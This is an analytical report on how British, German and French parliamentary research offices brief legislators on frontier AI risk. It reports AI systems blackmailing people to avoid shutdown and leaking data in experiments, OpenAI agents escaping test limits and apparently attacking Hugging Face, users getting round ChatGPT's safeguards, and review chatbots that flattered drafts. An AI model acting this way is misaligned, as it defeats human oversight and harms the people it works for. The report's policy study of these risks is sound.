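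The publications are less cautious about the possible economic benefits. The explainer's overview cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add 2.6 to 4.4 trillion dollars a year to the world economy. Gajjar writes that this is more than the UK's entire economic output of about 3.1 trillion, but only the upper part of the range exceeds that figure. Her 2024 article and the rapid response of May 2024 repeat the estimate, and none of the three gives a competing forecast. A member who read all three would remember a precise figure for the benefits but at most a phrase about the worst risks.

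One reason for this imbalance is that the explainer was meant as a technical introduction, and Gajjar referred readers to the coming POSTnote for the wider harms, including existential risks. But the POSTnote's key points do not mention severe risks. POST names 19 contributors, including three from the Ada Lovelace Institute, two from the Mozilla Foundation, one from Google and one from Google DeepMind. Others came from universities, a trade union body and civil liberties groups. None came from an organisation that works mainly on severe risks, though POST could have consulted one in Cambridge. This mix of contributors made it likely that the briefing would focus on privacy, work and liability.

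The best argument for POST's restraint on existential risk is that specialists had not settled the question. If POST had called the risk a fantasy or an emergency, members who disagreed might have stopped trusting its other briefings. That is a good reason not to take a side, but it does not justify leaving out the arguments. The House of Lords Library includes them in a neutral text, which reports the view of "some experts" that losing control of AI could be an existential risk if the AI controls something like weapons or financial systems.

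Including each view therefore informs members when they can also see who holds it and why. Otherwise, they learn only that experts disagree, which most of them already knew.

### The research lead for AI

Parliament can also consult academics who work there part-time. POST runs a Thematic Research Leads scheme with UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, in which researchers spend three days a week in Parliament and keep their university posts for the rest. According to POST's *Horizon scanning*, the scheme began as a pilot, with three academics due to start in January 2023. Bennett now counts eight, whose subjects include AI, business, climate and national security.

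Research leads, including the one for AI, contribute to briefings on bills, train parliamentary staff and help them answer complicated questions from members. If a company releases a model with new hacking abilities during a debate on cybersecurity, a committee's staff can ask the AI lead what this means, whereas a new POSTnote would take months.

Other academics help Parliament with AI for shorter periods. POST places some doctoral fellows with committees, and Bennett cites the Commons science committee's inquiry into the governance of AI as an example. Fellows leave after about three months, whereas a research lead can get to know the members and staff who deal with a subject.

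However, outsiders can check less of this work. A POSTnote lists its sources and main contributors, and reviewers with different views read it before publication. An answer to a member's question may have none of these checks. If the academic thinks severe risks are exaggerated, or that they are urgent, that opinion could influence the answer without anyone outside Parliament noticing.

### AI in POST's own research

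POST used AI to group thousands of suggested policy topics for its 2024 horizon scan. *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024) explains that the office asked parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 universities and colleges which policy issues would matter in the next two to five years. They submitted 2,903 topics through an online tool from the Open University. POST sorted these into 12 broad areas, then used AI prompts developed by the Open University to group the topics in each area into ten themes. Parliamentary staff checked the themes and the evidence behind them, and outside researchers reviewed the resulting articles.

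Bennett argues that AI let POST consult more people than it otherwise had the resources to. But each of the 120 themes covered about 24 suggestions on average, so a severe risk that only two or three experts raised could easily disappear into a general theme such as AI ethics and regulation. The staff who checked the themes could correct this, and the project's advisory committee included the deputy director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Even so, none of the scan's four articles with AI in their titles is specifically about severe risks.

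POST also uses AI to prepare its ordinary briefings. Fellows hold interviews online where possible so that software can transcribe and summarise them. The office has experimented with AI that reviews interview notes and condenses long briefings. POST's editorial policy is more reserved about AI. According to the policy, AI tools help staff find information, refine drafts and make texts more accessible, but people research, write and review everything POST publishes.

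The two accounts are compatible as long as staff check what the software produces. Interview summaries need particular care because, if one leaves out an expert's doubts about a claim, the fellow may write a more confident sentence than the interview supports. Experts named in the briefing can catch this when they review the draft, but unnamed experts may never see the draft.

Parliament has a policy on how its staff may use AI and has issued guidance to members, though these rules are still developing. In 2023, Sarah Davies, a senior House of Commons official, presented a six-point plan on AI to an international association of parliamentary administrators. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) revisits the plan with notes on how to update it.

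Bennett hopes that AI will help POST meet more requests without more staff. The office is also working with the House of Commons Library on short evidence reviews, which outside experts would help write. If these reviews are checked to POST's usual standards, they would be well suited to frontier AI, because members could read about a new danger while the government is still deciding how to respond.

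## UK parliamentary library briefings on frontier AI

The House of Commons Library and the House of Lords Library write for members who have to speak next week and cannot wait months for a POSTnote. Their papers mostly follow the parliamentary timetable, so they often cover a subject because members are about to debate it.

The Commons Library usually briefs members for a scheduled debate with a debate pack, which contains background material for that debate. The library's *Debate Pack* list for the first half of December 2025 includes packs on water scarcity, Fairtrade certification, cricket clubs and AI safety. Most came out one to three days before the debate. The Commons and Lords libraries also brief members on bills before second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles.

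The Commons and Lords Libraries publish much more often than POST. From 30 October to 13 November 2026, UK Parliament's *All publications* feed lists about 55 entries from the Commons Library, 15 from the Lords Library and two from POST. Some are new versions of older papers, and a few are duplicates. This pace rarely leaves the libraries time for the outside review that POST arranges.

The libraries also answer members' questions in confidence, so a peer can ask whether a campaign group's claim about AI is true without colleagues learning that he had doubts. This confidentiality means outsiders cannot tell how often members ask about frontier AI or how good the answers are.

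### Briefings without a government bill

No British government has introduced a bill on frontier AI since the Bletchley Park safety summit of November 2023. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The House of Lords Library describes how the government retreated from this promise. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had replaced a planned short bill with a more comprehensive one for the next session. In December, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that she was considering specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". The government's programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

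A government bill gives the libraries a text to explain and a deadline, but on AI they had to rely on backbench members for occasions to brief. One of these members introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords three weeks after the summit. Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation* describes the bill's main aim as creating a central AI Authority to oversee UK AI regulation. The Lords Library wrote a briefing for its second reading in March 2024. A new version followed in March 2025 but did not get past first reading, according to RPC's *Part 1 – UK AI regulation*. First reading is a formality without debate, so the library had none to prepare for.

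The table shows other papers on AI from the House of Commons Library's *Technology* list and the House of Lords Library's list. For the Lords papers, it gives the month of the debate.

| Month | Library | Subject | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Commons | Reading list on AI and government policy | None |
| April 2025 | Commons | AI in government departments | None |
| April 2025 | Commons | AI and intellectual property | Debate on 23 April |
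| December 2025 | Commons | AI safety | Debate on 10 December |
| January 2026 | Lords | Autonomous AI systems | Debate on 8 January |
| January 2026 | Commons | Labels for AI-generated content | None |
| January 2026 | Lords | Superintelligent AI | Debate on 29 January |
| March 2026 | Commons | AI regulation | None |
| June 2026 | Lords | AI and human relationships | Debate on 5 June |

Members who secure a debate choose its subject, which largely determines the question the library answers. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. No minister had proposed stopping its development, but the Lords Library titled its paper on the subject *Superintelligent AI: Should its development be stopped?*

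Hunt began his speech by thanking ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster also thanked the group and was encouraged that the Lords were debating the subject for the second time within a month (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). ControlAI has also drafted a bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. A campaign group that helps members raise a subject can therefore indirectly prompt a library to write about it, but does not decide what the library writes.

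### Three papers on AI risk and regulation

The Lords Library's *Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems*, written for the debate on 8 January 2026, gives the fullest public treatment of a severe risk. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned that future systems might evade human oversight.

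The paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, they stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competitors push them to automate. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines their supervision. Somebody might design it to do so, or its developers might accidentally give it goals that conflict with their own. The House of Lords Library illustrates the second possibility with an experiment in a simulated company, where models given harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

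This is much more useful than POST's brief mention of existential risk, because a member can see how the danger might arise. The paper also makes the uncertainty clear, reporting that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control, that some systems show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so, and that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

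Ten of the 18 notes in the paper's opening section cite the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and commissioned by the countries that attended the 2023 summit. Citing the report so often is sensible for a library that cannot review hundreds of studies itself, but it makes the section depend heavily on one group's judgement.

The paper provides less sourcing on whether superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. It says only that this is debated, and cites one magazine article on each side in a note. One is Andrea Miotti's article in *Time*, which calls for a ban. The paper later cites the same article as its source for ControlAI's position, but members would have to compare the notes to see that both passages rely on it.

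The paper ends by listing proposals without evaluating them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory testing of general-purpose systems before release. RAND, in research commissioned by the government, recommends agreed criteria for detecting loss of control and plans for containing it. The Center for AI Safety suggests that countries build "off switches" together and that cloud companies be liable for escaped AI running on their computers. The paper gives little coverage to AI's help with weapons or to major cyberattacks, because Fairfax had asked about control.

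The Lords Library's paper on superintelligence covers a more speculative subject. Its summary describes superintelligent AI as hypothetical and reports both a prediction that it might arrive "in a few thousand days" and sceptics' doubts. It also reports calls for a ban or stricter regulation and concerns about an existential threat. Members could therefore read the strongest claim about severe risks in the summary, whereas POST's explainer had left it out of its own.

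The Commons Library's main paper on AI law, *AI regulation in the UK* (Rough, 2026), does not address severe risks directly and refers members to a separate briefing on AI safety. Published on 31 March, it describes the same reliance on existing regulators that POST had reported in 2024. It has about two pages on Labour's approach to regulation and six on the party's wider AI policy, but only about one page and a list of further reading on outside opinion.

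Splitting the subject across separate papers keeps each one manageable, but a member who reads only about regulation will not learn why some people think the law is dangerously weak.

### What speakers used on 8 January 2026

The debate on Fairfax's question lasted 52 minutes, and twelve members and a minister spoke in it. Readers can compare their speeches with the Lords Library's paper using the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard, the official transcripts.

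Only Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative opposition, credited the House of Lords Library. He praised its "very helpful notes" for including a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that he said governments and companies use in many different ways. The library's paper for this debate defines superintelligent AI but not AGI. Camrose may have confused the two terms, or he may have followed the paper's link to a July 2023 library briefing that does define AGI.

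Other speakers made points that also appear in the paper:

- Lord Colgrain went through the Bletchley summit, the government's AI institute, Labour's missing legislation and a plan to expand the institute, all of which the library covers. However, he said that 28 countries had signed the summit's declaration, while the paper mentions 30 countries attending.
- Foster repeated the MI5 chief's remark that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm. The paper quotes the remark, but MI5 had also published the speech.
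- Baroness Kidron argued that people would lose control by building systems that nobody could see into or stop in time. Baroness Bennett warned against treating a computer's judgement as infallible. Both ideas resemble the paper's passive loss of control, though neither speaker used the term.
- Lord Goldsmith described an experiment in which an AI system tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. The library mentions blackmail but neither the engineer nor the shutdown, so he probably had another source.

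None of these similarities proves that the speaker used the paper, and material from other sources is easier to identify. Fairfax said that ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech, and he asked the government to prohibit superintelligence in the UK and seek an international ban. Baroness Ritchie credited the group's briefings for her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight". The library also presents the technical problem as unsolved, but it describes the government institute's research on it, including methods for monitoring AI and keeping it in line with human intentions.

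Peers drew on the Institution of Engineering and Technology as well as campaigners. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing in which the institution called for risk assessments to include financial harm and mental health. Lord Clement-Jones cited its figure that 46% of senior managers at engineering employers do not understand AI.

Speakers in the debate took much of their most alarming material from statements by AI researchers and company executives. Fairfax said that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%. He and Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Ritchie referred to it. The library's paper includes none of this and cites the organisation behind the 2023 statement only for its practical recommendations.

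Nobody repeated the paper's point that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, or mentioned RAND's proposals for emergencies, which a member could have turned into a specific question to the minister. Most speakers had about three minutes, and quoting a Nobel Prize winner's warning takes less time than explaining the difference between active and passive loss of control. The library's caution had little visible effect on the speeches, though it may have influenced members' views.

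The Commons debate on AI safety a month earlier followed a similar pattern. Iqbal Mohamed opened it by thanking two people from PauseAI, a campaign group, and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them. In the text from Parallel Parliament (2025), he cited the Commons Library only once, for the figure that data centres use 2.5% of the UK's electricity. The library had published its debate pack only the day before, so a member who had already written a speech would have had little reason to start again.

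### After the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. OpenAI later concluded that its agents had probably also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, asking for an update on this and other recent issues (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

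The libraries' published work shows no equally clear response. As of late November, the House of Lords Library's newest paper with AI in its title was about children, screens and social media. No entry in Parliament's feed for early November has AI in its title. The Lords Library had prepared a briefing for the second reading of the government's cyber security bill, due in the Lords on 14 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack two days later, so the briefing came too early to help members with the incident.

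The House of Commons Library may have responded by updating older papers. In early December, its AI regulation paper was at the top of a list that normally puts the newest entries first, and its AI safety paper was a few places lower, among entries from the autumn. This suggests the library had revised both since the summer. But the library describes the safety paper only as an introduction to possible risks, harms and governance, and the list does not mention agents, so the library might have revised that paper for other reasons.

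Updating a general introduction is a reasonable way to cover incidents not yet scheduled for debate, provided members know about the new version. Otherwise they may rely on the Lords Library's January paper. Its statement that AI systems could not undermine human control fairly reflected expert opinion at the time, but it needed at least a qualification after July.

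## Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag

Members of the Bundestag choose subjects for their technology assessment office, TAB, up to two years before they see the results, and the parties have to agree on the choice. The UK's parliamentary libraries, by contrast, mostly write for debates that are already scheduled. The German process suits slow-moving subjects better than AI, but in 2023 TAB finished a study of ChatGPT in less than three months. In 2026 it published a long report on whether AI makes it easier to build biological weapons.

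### The contract and the rapporteurs

The Bundestag's rules of procedure make its research committee responsible for technology assessment and allow it to hire a scientific institution, in practice the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), to do the work. The Bundestag (2025) says it put the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) outside its own administration to be close to researchers who already knew the field, keep the office flexible and make it harder for parties to influence the work.

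When the contract came up for renewal in 2018, the applicants presented themselves to the committee, which voted unanimously for KIT and two partners. The research institute IZT organises dialogue with citizens and interest groups, and the consultancy VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik identifies emerging technologies. KIT also won the contract for the period that began in 2023.

A small group of rapporteurs for technology assessment, one from each parliamentary group, has political control over TAB. They meet about once a month, prepare the committee's decisions on new subjects, discuss which outside experts to hire and decide whether to accept TAB's finished reports. They decide by consensus, which, taken literally, gives the smallest opposition party the same veto as the largest governing party. A party that has accepted a report cannot easily dismiss it later as its opponents' work, but the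 rapporteurs may never agree to take up a subject that bitterly divides their parties.

A study begins when a parliamentary group or a committee proposes a subject. By July 2024 the rapporteurs had picked twelve subjects from such proposals, enough work to last the office into 2026, according to TAB (2026). The committee agrees on a budget and schedule with the head of TAB. TAB's staff then do the research, usually drawing on outside expert reports, and write the report. Once the rapporteurs have accepted the report, the Bundestag can publish it as an official paper and discuss it in committee, where one committee leads and others advise. Between 2017 and March 2022, the committee on digital policy advised on eight TAB reports but did not lead on any.

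A full project ends with a long report and a four-page summary. TAB also writes profiles of about ten pages on emerging technologies and, since January 2025, compact studies on narrower questions. In 2024 and 2025 it completed eight full projects, six compact studies and 18 profiles.

The Bundestag has a separate research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, which is part of the parliamentary administration and resembles the House of Commons Library. An individual member can ask it a question, but TAB takes up a subject only with the support of a committee or a parliamentary group.

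### The ChatGPT study

The research committee commissioned the ChatGPT study in February 2023, within three months of the chatbot's release, and published it on 21 April, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024). TAB skipped several of its usual steps to save time. Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that there was no time to commission outside experts. He read the literature, attended events and held two online workshops, one with colleagues from Karlsruhe and one with other European technology assessment offices.

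Researchers had published little on ChatGPT beyond its technical side, so Albrecht used social networks and online media more than TAB normally would. He acknowledged that he had put gathering a lot of knowledge and critical questions quickly ahead of relying on established scientific evidence. He also left out the detailed policy options that TAB's reports normally include, and ended with questions for further debate.

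The members had their own reasons to be curious about ChatGPT. Albrecht reports that in its first few months it wrote or helped write texts including speeches in three state parliaments and an answer to a Bundestag member's written question. Its part in that answer became known only afterwards.

A large part of the study explains the technology. Developers train a model like the one behind ChatGPT in two stages. The model first processes about 300 billion fragments of text, largely without supervision, and adjusts its 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output. People then write sample answers and compare the model's own answers, and the developers use these ratings to make it better at conversation.

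Albrecht also describes a debate over whether such models understand a question. Some critics called them "stochastic parrots" that string words together by statistical pattern. Other researchers thought that the models' ability to interpret a task came from their size and that larger models might gain further abilities. Unlike POST's explainer, Albrecht names researchers on both sides in the text and gives their reasons.

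He gave an estimate of 1,287 megawatt hours for the electricity used to train GPT-3, and added in a footnote that other estimates ranged from 189 to 1,404. This showed members that nobody outside the company knew the exact figure.

Albrecht expected AI to automate at least part of many jobs that involve text or computer code, including in industries that earlier waves of computerisation had barely touched. He warned that the benefits could be shared unequally, because using the tools well takes skills that not everybody has or can easily acquire, and because prices would probably rise.

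Teachers hoped that chatbots would relieve them of routine tasks and allow new kinds of lessons. They feared that pupils would not learn basic skills and would cheat in exams, and they worried about data protection.

Language models opened up new research methods in fields such as the social sciences and genetics. But the models could not link their statements to sources, which limited their use in science. Albrecht also expected researchers to produce more papers with the help of AI, which would strain the scientific system.

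Because the models often make factual errors, he concluded that people can use them responsibly where they can judge the quality of the result or where factual accuracy matters less. This advice is useful for a member's own office as well as for legislation.

Albrecht worried about who controls the technology. Five companies had developed the 24 best-known models that generate text, images or other content, and only two models had come from universities without industry involvement. He wrote that public research was falling behind as development moved to a few companies with enough money and computing power.

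On severe risks, the study's summary covers only some forms of misuse: spam, more effective phishing attacks and targeted disinformation. It does not mention weapons or loss of human control. Albrecht warned that large quantities of deliberately harmful text could undermine trust in public debate, and that neither automatic detection nor better media skills were considered effective enough yet. With few exceptions, Albrecht stopped collecting information on 24 March, days before the call for a pause in AI training made the news and about two months before the statement on the risk of extinction.

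Two passages in the body of the study are nevertheless relevant to severe risks. Users had easily got round ChatGPT's safeguards after its release, and Albrecht thought nobody could foresee whether the safeguards would be sufficient. He also reported that unknown people had put Meta's LLaMA model on the internet, which raised security concerns because anyone could then adapt a powerful model to any purpose.

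Albrecht gave the AI Act cautious support. He wanted rules that would limit harmful developments without hindering innovation, and laws covering several countries, such as the planned EU act, seemed particularly suitable to him. The European Parliament's committees were about three weeks from voting on the bill. The Bundestag does not vote on EU regulations, so its members could use the study mainly to question the German government about its negotiating position.

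### The hearing of 26 April 2023

The research committee held a public hearing on ChatGPT with invited experts on the Wednesday after the study's publication. Members had five days to read the 90-page study, though a five-page summary pointed them to the relevant chapters. The rapporteurs commented on the study and the hearing in a Bundestag press release.

One of the experts was Tina Klüwer, who represented a start-up programme and the German AI Association, an industry group. In *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, Klüwer (2023) wrote that ChatGPT was "only" software, without a will or intentions of its own. She considered error and misuse the two biggest risks. For both, she favoured educating users and prosecuting criminals over restricting the technology.

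Klüwer was more worried that Germany would fall behind. She cited a survey in which only 9% of German companies used AI in 2022, and the share considering it had fallen from 30% to 25% in a year. Microsoft had invested several billion dollars in OpenAI, while the German company Aleph Alpha had received just under 30 million euros. She wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses, close gaps in liability law and require transparency, but not to regulate the algorithms themselves.

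Albrecht and Klüwer agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about disinformation. Klüwer argued that false text written by a machine does no more harm than false text written by a person. That may be true of a single article, but Albrecht was concerned about quantity, and a chatbot can write thousands of articles at almost no cost.

Klüwer got at least one figure wrong. She told members that Goldman Sachs estimated generative AI would increase world economic output by 7% a year, but the bank had forecast a total increase of 7% over ten years. A member who repeated her figure would have exaggerated the benefit more than tenfold. Interest groups often give members such numbers, and a hearing leaves little time to check them.

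The German government later took a position close to Klüwer's when it joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules on foundation models. Other companies and associations had lobbied for the same thing, so the similarity is not evidence that the hearing had any effect.

### Speed and the 2025 election

The ChatGPT study was unusually quick. EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* dates TAB's project on AI and biological weapons from September 2024 to April 2026, about 20 months. TAB commissioned two outside reports for it, one on existing regulation and one on the knowledge and equipment needed to make such weapons. According to ZNF's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence*, the second report took researchers in Hamburg and Vienna five months, which is longer than the whole ChatGPT study took.

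| | ChatGPT | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2023 | September 2024 |
| Outside expert reports | None | Two |
| Publication | 21 April 2023 | Summer 2026 |
| Public hearing | 26 April 2023 | 8 July 2026 |
| Outcome | Questions for further debate | Policy options |

One project does not establish an average, but the subjects the rapporteurs chose in 2024 were to occupy TAB into 2026, so one to two years seems normal. The extra time lets TAB bring in outside experts and develop policy options it can defend. On a subject like ChatGPT, however, it would also have meant that members received their study after the AI Act was finished.

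An early election in February 2025 caused further delays. TAB's rapporteurs had met nine times in 2024. After the election, the parties formed new committees, and the research committee did not reconvene until May. TAB introduced itself to the new members in early June, and the rapporteurs resumed their monthly meetings in September. They dealt first with TAB's reports on education, health and water supply, then with several finished studies awaiting acceptance. TAB held no larger events in the Bundestag in 2025.

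TAB's contract does not end with a parliamentary term, so its staff could continue working. But a report needs the rapporteurs' approval, and for much of 2025 there was no rapporteur group to approve one. By contrast, a research service that answers individual members can resume work as soon as they take their seats.

### Deepfakes and AI agents

In December 2025, TAB's compact study on deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people) was one of the first on AI to reach the new committee. According to TAB, the technology has improved rapidly since the first deepfakes appeared in 2017. People use it harmfully in many areas, but also for education and entertainment. The study examines gaps in the law and discusses possible technical, state and civil society responses.

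TAB's profile of "large action models" covers software that carries out tasks for a user on websites and in apps, such as booking a train ticket by clicking through the operator's website. TAB describes these models as AI agents that combine fixed rules with neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. It expects them to make computers more efficient to use but sees serious open questions about data protection, trust and regulation.

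These are reasonable concerns about an assistant that knows its user's passwords, but they are very different from the probable attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A ten-page profile is only meant to alert members to a subject, and they can ask for a full study. TAB's list of studies still running or newly commissioned by the end of 2025 includes studies on AI in education and in electricity grids, but none on AI agents.

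TAB has written more about cyberattacks, though mostly as a danger to infrastructure. One full report examines attacks on farms, food processing and supermarkets, and led to talks with federal and state authorities. TAB also warns of growing digital risks in its reports on energy, transport, health and water. A member who wants to know what a major AI-assisted cyberattack could do would find much of the answer in these reports, though their headings do not mention AI.

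### AI and biological weapons

The Bundestag's defence committee requested the project on biological weapons. In the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Harald König of TAB examines three developments behind the fear that AI could help people make such weapons. Chatbots might teach them what they need to know. Specialised AI models might design new toxins or more dangerous viruses. AI-controlled robotic laboratories might carry out experiments that now require manual skill.

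The evidence on chatbots is contradictory. In tests of biological knowledge, several language models have matched or clearly beaten human experts. König doubts that such tests measure the practical experience someone would need to produce and spread a pathogen. Other studies compared people who had access to a language model with people who had only the internet, and several of the larger ones found no statistically significant difference. In a more recent study, students with little or no biology training did much better on test questions when they used several models together, and sometimes matched or beat experts.

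König also points out that outsiders can hardly check many of these results, because the organisers often keep the tasks, the raw data or the assessors' qualifications secret, usually for security reasons. This secrecy is sensible, but it means a parliament has to trust the researchers, some of whom work for the companies that make the models.

In the most informative study, people without significant lab experience attempted some basic molecular biology tasks in a real laboratory. Those with a language model were no more successful than those with ordinary internet tools. König wants more trials of this kind, possibly at regular intervals. He considers it an open question whether people with a biology degree and lab experience would gain more, and whether specialised biological models would change the result.

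TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026) summarises his conclusion that nobody has yet shown whether AI makes biological weapons significantly easier to produce, and that this seems particularly unlikely for individuals without training and lab experience. This is only limited reassurance for members, because beginners are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but a trained biologist with bad intentions is probably more dangerous.

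The report discusses several precautions:

- Companies that manufacture DNA to order would have to check whether a customer's sequence could be dangerous.
- Developers would restrict access to the most powerful biological AI models according to their risk.
- Governments would strengthen international controls on biological weapons.
- Health services would prepare better for pandemics and other biological threats.

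TAB also recommends continuous monitoring, because the technology is changing quickly. Most of the precautions would be worth having even if AI added little to the danger. Checks on DNA orders would also hinder an attacker who did not use a chatbot, and preparation for pandemics also helps against natural ones. However, König warns that AI could redesign a harmful protein so that the software that screens DNA orders no longer recognises its gene.

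On 8 July 2026 the committee discussed the findings in public for an hour and a half. The programme in TAB's *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence* lists five invited experts, including the head of the German army's microbiology institute, a specialist in disarmament and the head of AI research at SecureBio, an American organisation that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics. The hearing also covered how to reduce the risks without holding back useful research.

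The committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach, and the five rapporteurs signed a preface that calls the report an up-to-date and well-founded source of information. They did not endorse any of the precautions, but members of all the parliamentary groups accepted a detailed assessment of a severe risk from AI, which few other parliaments in Europe have done.

### Generative AI in TAB's own work

TAB's staff began to test generative AI systematically in spring 2024, when they set up an internal working group. According to *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), they looked for uses at almost every stage of a study and asked other technology assessment offices about their plans. A data scientist joined in February 2025. The group worried that AI could narrow the range of perspectives in TAB's work and make the office dependent on companies whose commercial interests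 differ from those of independent research.

In November 2025, TAB adopted guidelines that allow staff to use AI for research, analysis, programming, drafting and translation (TAB 2025). The guidelines also apply to outside experts working for the office. Only people can be authors, and they remain responsible for accuracy, balance and avoiding plagiarism. They must check everything an AI tool produces against other sources, and disclose their use of AI unless the tool only corrected spelling or grammar. Unpublished expert reports may be entered only into tools that comply with data protection law and do not use the text for training.

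The guidelines rule out three uses:

1. Staff may not adopt AI-generated text without checking it.
2. They may not let AI decide on the quality of an expert report or a proposal.
3. For the time being, they may not use AI agents that log in to password-protected services on a user's behalf.

TAB will reconsider the third ban when the AI Act's rules on human oversight of such systems are clearer. TAB thus took a firmer position on using AI agents on its own computers than it had given the Bundestag.

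Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) report on two trials in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*. In the first, they used software to sort more than 1.2 million newspaper articles and social media posts into topics, and generative AI to summarise the topics. This helped them check their manual research and find gaps in it. But the collection of texts was unbalanced and the software produced some false results, so people had to spend a lot of time on checks.

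In the second trial, they created three chatbots to review drafts, acting as a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a panel of citizens. Staff from several European offices tested them on a joint report in Bern in October 2025. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition, hype and clumsy wording, but they also missed problems, praised the text too much and sometimes added unrequested political recommendations. Some participants thought the chatbots took more time than they saved.

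Mehler and colleagues conclude that AI saves time on small, repetitive tasks such as translation but has saved no significant time overall on complex ones. Their evidence is thin, consisting of their own experience and four short interviews with colleagues, but they had good reason to hope for a better result. According to the interviews, generative AI leads people to produce more text, which others then need AI to cope with, and this applies to members as well as staff. TAB's experience also casts doubt on Bennett's hope that AI will let POST meet more requests without more staff, since the time saved on a first draft may go into checking it.

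## The French office in which members of parliament write the reports

Members of parliament write the reports of the French office, OPECST. The office appoints deputies and senators as rapporteurs for each study, and they question the experts, present the findings to their colleagues and sign the report. At Germany's TAB, members of the Bundestag choose the subjects and accept the finished reports, but researchers write them.

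*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) lists 18 deputies and 18 senators as members of the office, known as OPECST. Parliamentary staff support them, and a scientific council of outside researchers advises the office. At a meeting in November 2024, Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs OPECST, told his colleagues that its work should reach the widest possible scientific consensus and that party positions belonged in the committees and the two chambers. The minutes of that meeting nevertheless contain several party positions (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024).

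| | 2017 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Senate economic affairs committee | Governing bureaus of both chambers |
| Date of request | 29 February 2016 | July 2023 |
| Adoption | 14 March 2017 | 28 November 2024 |
| Signed by | A Republican and a Socialist | A member of the National Rally, a Republican and a Socialist |

### The 2017 report

The deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot wrote OPECST's first main report on AI, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence", 2017). The office adopted it unanimously. According to one of the 2024 rapporteurs, they had called for AI that is as transparent and safe as possible.

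The 2017 report came out a few months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its competitors rely. It therefore could not prepare members for the technology that dominated later debates.

In September 2017 the mathematician Cédric Villani, a newly elected deputy, began preparing a national AI strategy for the prime minister, and his team used the office's report as one of its starting points. President Macron announced the strategy, worth 1.5 billion euros, in March 2018. Villani later praised the quality of the report in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*. This is good evidence that somebody with influence read the report, but not that any particular part of the strategy came from it.

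### The report on ChatGPT

In July 2023, as OPECST celebrated its 40th anniversary, the presidents of the two chambers made a rare joint request for a new study. The office appointed two deputies and two senators, two women and two men: Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, Patrick Chaize of the conservative Republicans, the Socialist Corinne Narassiguin and Huguette Tiegna of Macron's party. Tiegna lost her seat in the early election of July 2024 and could no longer present or sign the report, because only serving members may do so.

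The rapporteurs travelled to San Francisco and the Netherlands, and the list of people they heard takes up about 14 pages. On 26 March 2024, the office and the Senate's foresight delegation jointly questioned the two chairs of the government's AI commission (Sénat, 2024). The commission wanted France to invest 27 billion euros in AI over five years. The rapporteurs thought an investment of that size was unlikely.

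Their account of the technology is much more detailed than a POSTnote could be. It distinguishes symbolic AI, which applies logical rules, from connectionist AI, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. ChatGPT is connectionist, and Chaize described it to members as a sort of "super-statistics". Transformers improve on earlier systems by making better use of context when processing a word. The rapporteurs expected the next advances to come from combining the two approaches, because language models still could not reason logically about the physical world. They also expected AI to use less energy, handle images and sound as well as text, and carry out tasks more autonomously.

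Sabatou and colleagues also report that very large models can develop abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones. Some of these abilities become apparent only after the public starts using a model, and the rapporteurs thought this called for vigilance when companies release one. This matters to lawmakers because a regulator who tests a model before release may miss what it can do. The passage doesn't mention that other researchers had argued in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the way tests were scored.

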